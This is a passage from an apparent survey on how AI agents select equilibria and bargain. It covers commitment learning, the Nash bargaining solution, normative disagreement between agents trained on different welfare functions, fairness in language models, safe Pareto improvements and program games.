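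Agents can still get stuck in mutual defection if they rarely try good proposals. Zhu and colleagues therefore add an optional penalty during training for proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without an agreement. An agent trained this way is not purely selfish when it makes proposals, but it can still refuse any plan that doesn't benefit it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time, while their policies for acting without an agreement became pure defection. The decentralised version also reached cooperation, after larger swings. Agents that learned independently settled on mutual defection, as did agents that could sign contracts for payments. The second-best method used a mediator trained to maximise the total payoff.

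Two agents then played a game on a line, starting at opposite ends. At each step, an agent gained 1 for every cell it had advanced and lost 2 for every cell the other had advanced. Agents with commitments learned to stay where they started, while agents using the other methods did not.

A third game is closer to bargaining over an equilibrium. In each round, one agent can give up 1 so that the other gets 2. No agreement about a single round helps both, and without an agreement both get 0. When Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns, which gave each an average of 0.5 per round. A binding coin toss to decide who gives up 1 would give each agent the same expected payoff in a single round, but the agents could propose only definite actions.

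The method also worked with two, three, five and ten agents in a public goods game, where each agent does better by letting the others contribute. The agents accepted more than 99% of joint proposals.

All these games have an obvious even-handed agreement. Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky would be a harder test, because the penalty does not help there. If the fallback is the mixed equilibrium, either concert leaves both agents better off than the fallback, so the penalty applies to neither proposal. Agents that trained separately could still have learned conflicting conventions.

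### Generating the payoffs directly

A system can also learn to produce the Nash solution without searching for strategies. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, use a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. The model starts with random numbers and removes the noise in steps until it has a pair of payoffs. During the last steps, a correction pushes the pair towards a larger product of gains and away from payoffs below either side's fallback.

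Singh and colleagues make this correction because people often make poor deals, and a model that imitates them learns to do the same. They measure the quality of deals with "Nash efficiency", the average product of gains as a share of the product at the Nash solution. They tested the model on synthetic problems, on Deal or No Deal, and on CaSiNo, a collection of human negotiations over food, water and firewood for a camping trip.

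| Data | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic problems | 24.29% | 99.45% |
| CaSiNo | 5.64% | 54.24% |
| Deal or No Deal | 67.47% | 88.67% |

With the correction, every pair gave both sides at least their fallback. Running the correction from the first step instead of only near the end lowered efficiency on the synthetic problems to 59.29%.

The correction assumes an efficient frontier, although Singh and colleagues say that the model does not need to know it. The correction treats the attainable payoffs as a quarter of a disc with radius 1, whatever the parties are dividing. If both fallbacks are 0, the Nash solution on that disc always gives each side about 0.71, for a product of 0.5. The Deal or No Deal results imply this reference value, since the corrected model's reported product of 0.4434 is 88.67% of 0.5. The score therefore seems to measure closeness to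 one fixed point more than success at finding the best division of particular books and hats.

Even if agents in a base game knew the correct payoff pair, they would still have to find a joint strategy that yields it. Solving the program over correlated equilibria gives them both the lottery and the payoffs.

### What each method needs to know about the other side

| Method | What it assumes about the other side's payoffs |
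|---|---|
| Program over correlated equilibria | The whole payoff table and the fallback are known |
| Littman and Stone | The whole payoff table is known |
| Shedlezki and Agmon | The other's start and destination are known, and the map then gives its travel times |
| Li and colleagues | The simulator knows all payoffs in training; in play, the agent infers the other's private values |
| Zhu and colleagues | In training, the penalty on proposals uses estimates of every agent's expected returns |
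| Singh and colleagues | The other's fallback and priorities are known |

Monte Carlo Negotiation Search, from the section on binding agreements, likewise takes both players' payoffs from the rules of the game.

Agents from different developers would often have to ask each other for this information, and the answers affect the result. Suppose the friends in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky use the Nash solution with a fallback of (0, 0). If both are honest, they toss a fair coin, and the column player expects 1.5. If the column player claims that Bach is worth 0 instead of 1, the product to maximise becomes (2 + 2p)(2 − 2p), where p is the probability of choosing Bach. This is largest when p is 0, so a solver that works correctly from the false payoff always chooses Stravinsky, and the column player gets 2.

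The agents that Li and colleagues trained for Deal or No Deal infer the other side's values from its offers rather than from such claims. But an opponent who knows this can make misleading offers, for example by holding out for a hat it doesn't want and then giving it up in exchange for the books.

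## Agents with different standards of fairness

Two agents can know each other's payoffs exactly and still fail to coordinate because they disagree about what is fair. Ślepowroński's *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore* describes a game in which Adam and Eve each go to one of ten places, hoping to meet. If they miss each other, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. Three of the places matter here.

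| Place | Adam's payoff | Eve's payoff | Bargaining solution that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 28 | 26 | Egalitarian |
| 7 | 34 | 22 | Nash |
| 8 | 40 | 18 | Utilitarian |

Suppose Adam follows the utilitarian rule and Eve follows the egalitarian one. Adam goes to place 8, Eve goes to place 6, and they get 4 and 2. If Adam had accepted Eve's rule, he would have got 12 less than if both had followed his, but 24 more than he actually got. If Eve had accepted Adam's rule, she would have got 8 less than if both had followed hers, but 16 more than she actually got.

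Players can therefore use a fairness rule to select an equilibrium only if they share the rule, just as a rule about which side of the road to drive on works only if other drivers follow it. But Adam and Eve each have a reason to prefer one fairness rule to another, whereas drivers rarely care which side they all use.

### Where impartial rules agree

Stastny and colleagues describe two companies that train their negotiating agents separately. The researchers use the term "normative disagreement" for agents whose training reflects inconsistent welfare functions. The scope for such disagreement depends on the game's payoffs. Stastny and colleagues first require a welfare function to be impartial, meaning that swapping the two players' payoffs does not change the score.

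This requirement can rule out some efficient equilibria. Suppose two friends get payoffs of (15, 10) at one concert and (1, 11) at the other. Both outcomes are efficient, and the column player prefers the second. But an impartial rule has to score (1, 11) the same as (11, 1), and (15, 10) is better than (11, 1) for both players. So the column player can't defend the second concert with any impartial rule that favours improvements for everyone.

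In symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, all the usual welfare functions accept choosing the concert by tossing a fair coin that both friends can see, so agents with different standards of fairness have an obvious compromise. Stastny and colleagues argue that every impartial welfare function recommends the coin. This is slightly too strong, because the utilitarian rule also permits choosing either concert outright, and an unusual function such as the sum of squared payoffs would prefer either concert to the coin.

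In the asymmetric version, impartiality does not rule out either concert or the coin toss, since each is best under one of the usual welfare functions. The companies could therefore each choose a defensible standard and still deploy agents that cannot coordinate.

### Training agents on different welfare functions

To test this, Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four games. Two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

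The other two games, repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky and an asymmetric Coin Game, have several defensible outcomes. The Coin Game has two kinds of coin. The players can take a "cooperation coin" only by moving onto it together, and it benefits one of them more. Only the player of the matching colour can take a "disagreement coin". The players get the highest total payoff by always taking cooperation coins. Under a standard that also values equality, the player who gains less from those coins would sometimes take a disagreement coin.

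The researchers used two kinds of learning algorithm. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, an agent has no explicit welfare function and adjusts its policy by taking into account how the change will affect what the other agent learns next. The second algorithm, a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, uses an explicit welfare function. It trains a cooperative policy that maximises this function and a punishment policy that harms the other player, and it switches to punishment when it detects a defection. Some of these agents maximised the sum of the payoffs, while others used an "inequity-averse" function, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards.

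Agents from separate training runs then played each other. Stastny and colleagues scored each pair from 0 (a failure to cooperate) to 1 (the best possible result under at least one of the experiment's welfare functions). The agents usually cooperated in the games with one obvious way to do so. In the asymmetric games, scores fell a little when the agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

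LOLA agents can fail to coordinate even when no one has chosen a standard of fairness. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to cooperate in every run, and every pairing of agents from different runs also cooperated. But in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, agents in different runs settled on different efficient outcomes, then failed to coordinate when paired with each other.

These scores do not measure how often normative disagreement would arise in practice. The researchers discarded some tit-for-tat agents that were supposed to maximise the total payoff in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky but learned the egalitarian outcome instead. In the asymmetric Coin Game, most LOLA runs ended close to the same egalitarian outcome, so pairs with nominally different standards did little worse than pairs with the same one.

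### Agents that can change their norm

The tit-for-tat agents fail for a different reason in each game. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, they don't count going to the wrong concert as defection, so they don't punish it, and they have no other response to it. In the asymmetric Coin Game, they sometimes mistake another standard of fairness for cheating and punish it.

Stastny and colleagues therefore gave the agent a set of welfare functions, one of which it uses at the start. If the other agent's behaviour fits a different function in the set, the agent draws a new function at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. They call such a policy "norm-adaptive". The table gives the scores in the asymmetric Coin Game.

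| First agent accepts | Second agent: sum only | Second agent: inequity-averse only | Second agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The agents score 0.12 when the first accepts only the sum and the second accepts only the inequity-averse function. The score rises to 0.91 if only the first agent accepts both functions, and to 0.69 if only the second does.

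The same two standards score 0.92 when the agents swap places, probably because the players gain unequally from the cooperation coin. An inequity-averse player who gains less occasionally takes a disagreement coin, which a sum-maximising partner punishes as defection. A sum-maximiser who gains less never takes a disagreement coin, so this conflict does not arise. How badly two standards conflict can therefore depend greatly on which player holds which standard.

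### The price of flexibility

An agent that accepts more norms is easier to exploit. If the agent will follow either of two welfare functions and its opponent will follow only the inequity-averse one, they always end up with the opponent's choice.

An agent can also exploit the other by accepting both norms but drawing its favourite more often. Suppose the friends in repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky each draw a concert at random, draw again whenever their choices differ, and stay with the first concert on which they match.

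| Row player's chance of drawing Bach | Column player's chance of drawing Stravinsky | Average number of missed concerts | Chance of settling on Bach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 4.6 | 50% |

If only the column player leans towards its favourite and the row player is even-handed, the column player gets its favourite nine times in ten and causes no extra delay. If both players lean towards their favourites, neither gains an advantage and they miss more than four times as many concerts.

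Choosing which norms to accept is therefore itself a game. If we ignore the few missed concerts, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

| Which norms to accept | Column accepts both | Column accepts only Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Row accepts both | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Row accepts only Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This game has the structure of Chicken, so a company that expects most other agents to be flexible has a reason to deploy an inflexible one. Stastny and colleagues allow for higher-order norms about how to choose among norms, but agents can disagree about those too.

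The trade-off does not depend on this algorithm. Suppose that going to either concert together is an equilibrium and each friend follows the norm that favours him or her. The row player can then get at most 2, because if following the Bach norm against a Stravinsky player gave more than 2, going to Stravinsky together would not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, the column player can get at most 1. The payoffs (2, 1) are the Pareto meet minimum from the section on agreements that nothing enforces. An agent that does better than this against inflexible opponents is no longer playing its part of an equilibrium, so some opponent can take advantage of it. Agents can also do worse. If each punishes violations of its own norm, the row player keeps going to Bach, the column player to Stravinsky, and both get 0.

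This is early evidence from small networks that knew each other's rewards. The researchers supplied both the list of welfare functions and the procedure for switching between them. Stastny and colleagues suggested that future agents might instead discuss which principles to use. Language models can at least hold that discussion, and later experiments have placed them in richer games.

### Two players and one province

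In the board game Diplomacy, seven European powers compete for provinces called supply centres, and one player's gain is another's loss. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the scoring so that everyone can gain from peace. Each winter, a player earns one point for every supply centre it controls and loses one for every military unit it keeps. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to maximise its own total. Disarming therefore raises a player's score, but it may tempt neighbours to invade.

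In a simplified version, each player starts with one home centre and can claim one neutral centre next to it. In the best equilibrium of this kind, all players claim their neutral centres, disband their units in the first winter and earn 2 points a year from then on. If anyone breaks the agreement, the others rearm and take that player's centres.

Mukobi and colleagues then add a player who has to share a neighbour's neutral centre, so one of the two must give it up and earn only 1 point a year. They prove that this game has two efficient equilibria, which differ only in who gets the centre. Each of the two players prefers the equilibrium where the other gives it up.

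These two players are in mirror-image positions, so a coin toss would be an obvious solution. The real map is not symmetrical. Mukobi and colleagues expect similar disputes in the Balkans, where Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy can all reach some of the same four neutral centres. Austria could claim Serbia because Serbia is next door, or because Austria has fewer alternatives. The players could justify many divisions, and they also have to keep one another from rearming while they argue.

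In games among copies of the same model, the strongest agents, built on GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, achieved high welfare by disarming together. They were also highly exploitable, since an agent willing to attack could take centres that the others had left undefended. The experiments measured exploitability and the product of the players' scores, so we cannot tell how well the agents settled disputes over a particular province, and the models are now three years old. But the results fit the trade-off that Stastny and colleagues found, though these agents were far more capable than theirs and had no hand-written list of norms.

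### Fairness as an evolved convention

People often divide things without discussing any principle. When a dish runs short at a polite dinner party, the guests usually share it without a word. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, uses this example to argue that fairness norms evolved to select equilibria.

Binmore's argument starts from repeated games, in which people who meet often enough and care about the future can sustain almost any outcome that they all prefer to their starting point, because each fears losing the others' cooperation. Early human groups therefore had many possible equilibria and, without a dominant leader to choose one, needed a quick way to settle on the same one. Binmore thinks that they came to act as if they had bargained without knowing which of the parties they would turn out to be. The philosopher John Rawls made this imagined situation, the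 "original position", famous as a test of justice, while Binmore sees it as a description of something people already do.

Binmore argues that this imagined bargaining leads to a weighted form of the egalitarian solution when nothing outside the group enforces agreements. Each person's gain is proportional to a weight that measures how much the society thinks that person deserves. He suggests that people get the procedure from biology and the weights from their culture, much as all people have a capacity for language but learn different languages.

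The fair outcome depends heavily on the weights. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky with a fallback of (0, 0), it is always Stravinsky if the weights are equal, a coin toss if the row player's weight is twice the column player's, and always Bach if the row player's weight is four times as large. Two agents could therefore both follow Binmore's procedure but go to different concerts because they use different weights. Binmore expects the weights in a stable society to drift until the weighted egalitarian solution coincides with the Nash solution, which in this example happens at a ratio of two to one.

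Even if this account is right, it explains only why a norm prevails. Binmore notes that a poor relative who took a generous helping at an eighteenth-century table would have been in trouble. Everyone at the table might have agreed on the relative's fair share, but their agreement does not make that share just. Ślepowroński points out that the weights reflect existing differences in power, so an "egalitarian" outcome may not be equal in any ordinary sense. Rawls designed the original position to remove the influence of status, but status still affects the outcome in Binmore's version.

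Binmore would accept part of this, since he rejects moral absolutes and concedes that a different evolutionary history would have produced a different way of selecting equilibria. His case for applying the original position to larger questions is practical. People already have this tool, so they may as well use it. Ślepowroński replies that a practical case must compare it with other ways of coordinating, such as markets and hierarchies, and that a norm suited to small bands of hunter-gatherers may work badly in a large society. The commentary *Justice* (2006) objects that Binmore's naturalism is one doctrine among many, and that people who hold different doctrines still need political principles they can all accept.

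Binmore's explanation is also in dispute. He assumes that people care only about themselves, so he has to assume that hunter-gatherers watched each other closely enough to enforce cooperation. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, argues that this makes it hard to see why intuitions about justice would have evolved.

### How language models divide gains

Language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up some human conventions about fairness. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with agents built on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents are programs that use the other players' past decisions to estimate what they want, then propose whichever trade has the highest expected value for themselves.

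The agents played in groups of three and traded coloured chips. Each group consisted entirely of people or of one kind of program. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours, from $0.10 to $1.00. Each player made three proposals.

The Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% of the highest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o did about equally well, at 54% to 69%, and Gemini achieved 42% to 45%. People tended to offer one chip for one chip. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and some of their proposals would have left them worse off. Other language models usually accepted these offers. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused.

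Qian and colleagues interpret the one-for-one trades as a sign of fairness norms, and many participants described their aims that way. But a trade with equal numbers of chips can be very unequal in value. If one player values blue at $0.20 and red at $0.50, and another values blue at $0.90 and red at $0.40, the first gains $0.30 by trading a blue chip for a red one, while the second gains $0.50. Since players can't see each other's values, one-for-one trades may be popular partly because they are the only even trades that everyone can recognise.

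Generous language models would probably get worse deals than agents that bargain like the Bayesian ones if the two negotiated, though the experiment did not test this. The language models date from 2024, and newer ones may concede less.

Other studies find that models depart from human standards of fairness. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that models' divisions of resources did not match people's preferences, and that the models failed to use money to compensate whoever received less. Some behaved quite differently when they chose from a list of divisions instead of proposing their own. In much of this research, a model divides things between other people. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) instead makes the model one of the parties, which is closer to a negotiating agent's position, and compares it with people on the same problems.

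Agents that agree readily can still reach unfair or inefficient deals. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), models negotiated contracts between buyers and sellers in 160 tasks. They reached agreement easily, but their deals often wasted some of the possible gains or divided them unequally, and these were separate problems.

### Whether shared training makes standards converge

If models from different developers learned the same standard from similar text, normative disagreement might mostly disappear. There is some evidence for a common starting point. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) tested models in the dictator game, where one player alone decides how to divide a sum of money, and found that they often strongly preferred fairness. According to *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026), Bhattacharya and colleagues traced fairness in language models' bargaining to pretraining,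 the initial training on large amounts of text.

Later training can undo a tendency towards even splits. The same paper cites work by Lewis and colleagues in which training agents to maximise their own reward eliminated the even splits in Deal or No Deal, a game in which agents divide books, hats and basketballs. Chawla and colleagues later recovered nearly even splits by changing the training curriculum. Two developers who start from similar models could therefore produce agents with different standards if only one of them trains its agent to maximise its own reward.

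*Benevolent Dictators?* found that how a model divided the money also changed significantly with its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or user gives it. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors of LLMs in Ultimatum Games* (2025), researchers gave models fair, greedy or selfless beliefs before they bargained over a division. Two fair agents always reached agreement, and two greedy ones still did so 93.7% of the time.

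The people who write agents' instructions differ too. *Agentic Interactions* describes an experimental market in which people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. Although the agents used similar models, the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and the variation was related to who wrote the instructions and their characteristics.

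Public expectations could make agents' standards of fairness more alike. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) reports two experiments, with 2,658 people in total, that compared how people judge humans with how they judge language models acting for humans. In the dictator game, participants judged eight of the eleven possible divisions less appropriate when a model made them, including every division that gave the model's side more than half. A company might therefore prefer an even-handed agent to avoid criticism, at least where the other side cannot refuse.

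But most of these experiments involve a sum of money or a set of goods, where an equal split is easy to recognise. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, always going to Stravinsky gives the players equal payoffs, while tossing a coin gives each concert an equal chance. Two models with the same strong preference for equality could still choose different rules, and would then end up at different concerts half the time.

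## Gaining from an agreement without settling which equilibrium is played

Two drivers in Chicken who are each nearly certain that the other will swerve have no deal they would both accept, because no outcome gives both of them as much as they expect. Talking may not settle which of them is right, or what a fair split would be. But both would like a crash to do less damage, and they might be able to agree on that without resolving either disagreement.

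*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) studies agreements of this kind. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how a game is played that leaves every player at least as well off as in the original game, however that game would have been played. In the paper's setting, principals send representatives to play for them. By default, each principal tells its representative to play as well as it can. The principals can instead agree to have their representatives consider only some of the strategies and pursue payoffs that differ from the principals' own.

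*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties who would otherwise go to war over some territory. They could tell their delegates to accept a lottery in which each side has the same chance of getting the territory as it would in the war. Both sides would then avoid the losses from fighting. They do need to agree on the probability, however, and countries on the brink of war often disagree about who would win.

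### Two games with the same structure

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, call equilibrium selection "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". They therefore compare games by making assumptions about how play in one relates to play in the other, without predicting how anyone will play either game.

The most useful relation is isomorphism. Two games are isomorphic if we can match each player's actions in one game with its actions in the other so that a payoff of v always becomes mv + b, where m is positive. The values of m and b can differ between players but not between outcomes. Rescaling payoffs this way doesn't change how a player ranks any two lotteries. The two games therefore have the same equilibria, and if an action is a bad choice in one game, the matching action is a bad choice in the other.

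The theory then needs two assumptions:

- **Players drop dominated actions.** An action is strictly dominated if another action gives the player more whatever the others do. Players never use such an action, and they play the rest of the game as if it did not exist.
- **Players play isomorphic games alike.** If both drivers would dare in one version of Chicken, both would choose the matching action in an isomorphic version.

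Neither assumption says which equilibrium the players will reach, or whether they will reach one at all.

People sometimes break the first assumption, as some of Charness's speakers did when they kept a promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A capable agent might avoid dominated actions but still let them influence its choice among the others. Removing an option that nobody would choose can change the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so agents who decide how to play by imagining a Kalai-Smorodinsky bargain might play differently without a dominated action.

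The assumption about isomorphic games fails for players who rely on labels or other focal points, which can change while the payoffs keep their structure. It can also fail for agents that compare their payoffs with the other side's, because changing one player's units can change the outcome under the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. Such a change does not affect the outcome under Nash bargaining or risk dominance. Finally, a driver might take more care when a crash means a loss of 9 than when it means a loss of 2. If the payoffs captured everything the driver cared about, rescaling them would make no difference, but real estimates of payoffs are seldom that complete.

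### Chicken with a way to concede

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) give the column driver in Chicken one additional action, conceding.

| Chicken with Concede | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The column driver always does better by swerving than by conceding, so we can drop "concede" and expect the drivers to play ordinary Chicken. But conceding produces a total payoff of 8, and nothing else produces more than 6. The drivers can share this larger total if they can commit to a payment.

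They do this with a token game. Each driver privately writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and both then reveal what they wrote. The words have an effect only because the drivers signed a contract in advance that specifies what they must do in the real game for each pair of words.

| Row driver writes | Column driver writes | What the contract requires | New payoffs | Original payoffs |
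|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | Swerve | Column concedes, row pays 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Swerve | Dare | Column concedes, row pays 5 | 3, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Swerve | Swerve | Column concedes, row pays 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Dare | Dare | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 | −9, −9 |

Every payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so the token game is isomorphic to ordinary Chicken. If the drivers play both games the same way, neither can be worse off for signing the contract, whatever they would have done without it.

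Suppose each driver is 98% sure that the other will swerve. Each then expects 14 × 0.98 − 9 = 4.72 from daring in the original game. They would accept a fixed outcome only if it gave them at least 9.44 in total, but only 8 is available. Each expects 0.5 × 4.72 + 2.5 = 4.86 from the token game, so both sign. Both then write "dare", which gives each an expected payoff of −2 instead of the −9 they would have got without the agreement. Signing therefore improves each driver's expected payoff by 7, although each thought it would add only 0.14.

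If both drivers write "dare", the contract still makes them crash five times in twelve, so both would then rather cancel it. But if they expected to cancel it, writing "dare" would no longer be risky, and a driver who was counting on the other's fear of a crash would not have signed.

### Where the extra payoff comes from

The same method fails in ordinary Chicken. The outcomes (5, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3) are all efficient, so a token game cannot raise one driver's payoff at any of them without lowering the other's. Each driver's payoffs of 1, 3 and 5 must therefore stay the same. A formula of the form mv + b that leaves two different numbers unchanged leaves every number unchanged, so the drivers can't raise the crash payoff of −9 without changing the structure of the game. For the same reason, a token game can't help in symmetric Bach or Stravinsky.

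The gain has to come from joint actions that the players would never reach by themselves. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives an example that needs no payments. Two countries dispute part of a sea passage that melting ice has opened. Each can claim either the disputed part or the whole passage, with its navy or by announcement. Claiming the whole passage is dominated, because it causes an international outcry that helps the other country.

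By default, the countries therefore play a form of Chicken over the disputed part. A country that sends its navy alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. They get 2 each if both only make announcements, and −10 each if both send their navies. But if both claim the whole passage and only one sends its navy, the payoffs are 8 and −1, for a total of 7. By using a public lottery to decide which country plays which role, they can turn (5, 0) into (5, 2). In their token game, each payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2, so war becomes (−4, −4), which they can produce with an even lottery between war and two announcements. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld list −5.5 for this outcome, which does not fit their formula.)

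### Burning, paying and betting

Players can construct token games more often if they can make other kinds of commitment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) consider three kinds, and the table gives the conditions under which each makes an improvement possible. The "default game" is the game that remains after the players drop dominated actions. The first condition applies only to two-player games.

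| The players can also | An isomorphic improvement exists if |
|---|---|
| Burn some of their own payoff | No outcome of the default game is efficient in the full game, or just one payoff pair is, and it includes one player's best payoff in the default game |
| Pay each other | No outcome of the default game has the full game's highest total, or one player gets the same payoff in all those that do, and this is that player's best or worst |
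| Sell a bet to an outsider | The default game's outcomes have different totals, or a dropped outcome has a higher total |

For burning and payments, the player singled out in the condition must also have at least one other payoff in the default game.

Destroying payoff can help. In one example, a token game turns (4, 0) into (5, 0), but every joint strategy that gives player 1 more than 4 also gives player 2 more than 0. The players therefore commit to an outcome worth (5, 5), and player 2 commits to burning its 5. If player 2 kept some of it, its payoffs would no longer fit the original game's structure, and player 1 could not rely on player 2 to play as before. In two-player games where an ordinary token game offers no improvement, burning can make only one of the players better off.

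Payments help in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky if the payoffs are in money. Bach is the only outcome with the highest total payoff, 5, and it gives the row player 4, the most that player can get in the original game. A token game can therefore replace each of the row player's payoffs v with 0.5v + 2 and leave the column player's payoffs unchanged.

| Token game with payments | Token Bach | Token Stravinsky |
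|---|---|---|
| Token Bach | 4, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Token Stravinsky | 2, 0 | 3, 2 |

When both choose Stravinsky in the token game, they actually go to Bach and the row player pays 1, so the payoffs are (3, 2). The column player gains nothing in any cell. It cannot charge a fixed fee for signing, because the row player would then be worse off when both choose Bach.

This example also shows how the assumption about isomorphic games can fail. The original totals are 5 for Bach and 4 for Stravinsky, so two utilitarian agents would both go to Bach. In the token game, both totals are 5, so the agents face a tie and may break it in different ways.

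An outside bettor makes an improvement possible even in ordinary Chicken. The drivers commit to both swerving in the real game, whatever they write in the token game, and to making payments that leave each with the payoff it would have had in the original game. If both write "dare", swerving gives each driver 3, but each must end up with −9, so together they pay 24 to the holder of a security that they sold in advance. Nobody crashes, but a driver who writes "dare" still risks a payoff of −9.

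A buyer who expects each driver to write "dare" with probability 1/6 values the security at 24/36 = 2/3. If the drivers sell it at this price and split the money, each is better off by 1/3 in every outcome. The buyer is making an ordinary bet and can lose money.

The sale must not affect how the drivers play. They must not commit to a strategy before the sale, because they could then raise the price by making a double dare more likely. The buyer must have no influence over them, since it profits when they do badly. The price must also stay secret until they have played, in case a driver takes a high price as a sign that the other will dare. If no outsider is willing to estimate the probability of a double dare, two unrelated pairs of drivers can swap securities instead.

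### How often an improvement exists

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested most of these methods on 350,000 two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. They drew each payoff at random between 0 and 1. The last two rows of the table cover Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method, in which the representatives pursue altered payoffs.

| What the players can commit to | An improvement exists | Both players can gain |
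|---|---|---|
| One fixed lottery over outcomes | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| One fixed lottery, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |
| Altered payoffs for representatives | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Altered payoffs, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |

Payments make token games useful about five times as often. But in 71% of the games where they help, only one player can gain, as in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. The other player has no reason to refuse or to make an effort.

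The results also depend on which actions the players drop. If they drop every action that is worse than some mixture of other actions, the figure rises from 9.0% to 13.5% for ordinary token games and from 46.3% to 51.6% with payments. Larger random games are less likely to contain actions the players can drop. Real negotiations don't have random payoffs, so these percentages are better for comparing the methods than for predicting how often any of them would help.

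Finding an improvement is fairly easy for token games, because linear programming can decide whether one exists and find the best one by many standards. For representatives with altered payoffs, deciding whether an improvement exists is NP-complete, though the researchers could still do it for games of this size by searching.

### Which improvement?

Players who do not have to choose an equilibrium may still have to choose among safe Pareto improvements. In Chicken with Concede, the drivers have 2 more to share than in ordinary Chicken. The row driver could propose a token game that adds 2 to its own payoff in every outcome and nothing to the column driver's. The column driver could propose the reverse. Both are safe Pareto improvements, but they give the extra 2 to different drivers.

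Even drivers who want to treat each other equally can disagree about how to change the payoffs. They could add 1 to every payoff, which turns the crash into (−8, −8), or use the earlier formula, 0.5v + 2.5, which turns it into (−2, −2). A driver who expects more than 3 from the original game prefers to add 1, and a driver who expects less prefers the formula. The choice therefore reveals how confident a driver is, and drivers already have a reason to appear confident.

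Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how much the players' interests conflict in the random games where both can gain but prefer different improvements. Payments create more ways to gain, but also more conflict over which improvement to choose. With token games and payments, a player who accepts the other's favourite improvement gets on average 8.6% of the most it could have gained, compared with 46% with altered payoffs for representatives and no payments. If the players use the Nash solution to choose an improvement, these averages rise to 62% and 82%.

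If the players fail to agree on an improvement, they can still play the original game, so failing to agree need not make them worse off. But they may then crash, just as they would have if they had never sought an improvement. Program games partly solve this problem.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action in the base game. In 1984, Preston McAfee described a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different program.

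Programs that can read each other's code can still make incompatible demands. DiGiovanni and colleagues show this with the Scheduling Game, in which two principals send AI assistants to arrange a meeting. Each assistant picks one of three time slots, and the principals meet only if both pick the same one. Meeting at Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, and Slot 2 reverses these payoffs. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and not meeting is worth nothing to either.

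Suppose each principal thinks the other will probably submit a program that demands its own favourite slot but gives in to any program that always insists. The best reply is a program that always insists. If both principals reason this way, one assistant insists on Slot 1 and the other on Slot 2, so the meeting never takes place. Each principal chose the best program given its beliefs about the other, but those beliefs were wrong.

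DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore add a second stage to the programs. A renegotiation program contains a default program, such as "always Slot 1", and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with outcomes at least as good for both players. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default program.
2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
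3. It uses its rule to find a replacement for that outcome.
4. If the other program's rule gives the same replacement, it plays its part in that. Otherwise, it does what its default program would have done.
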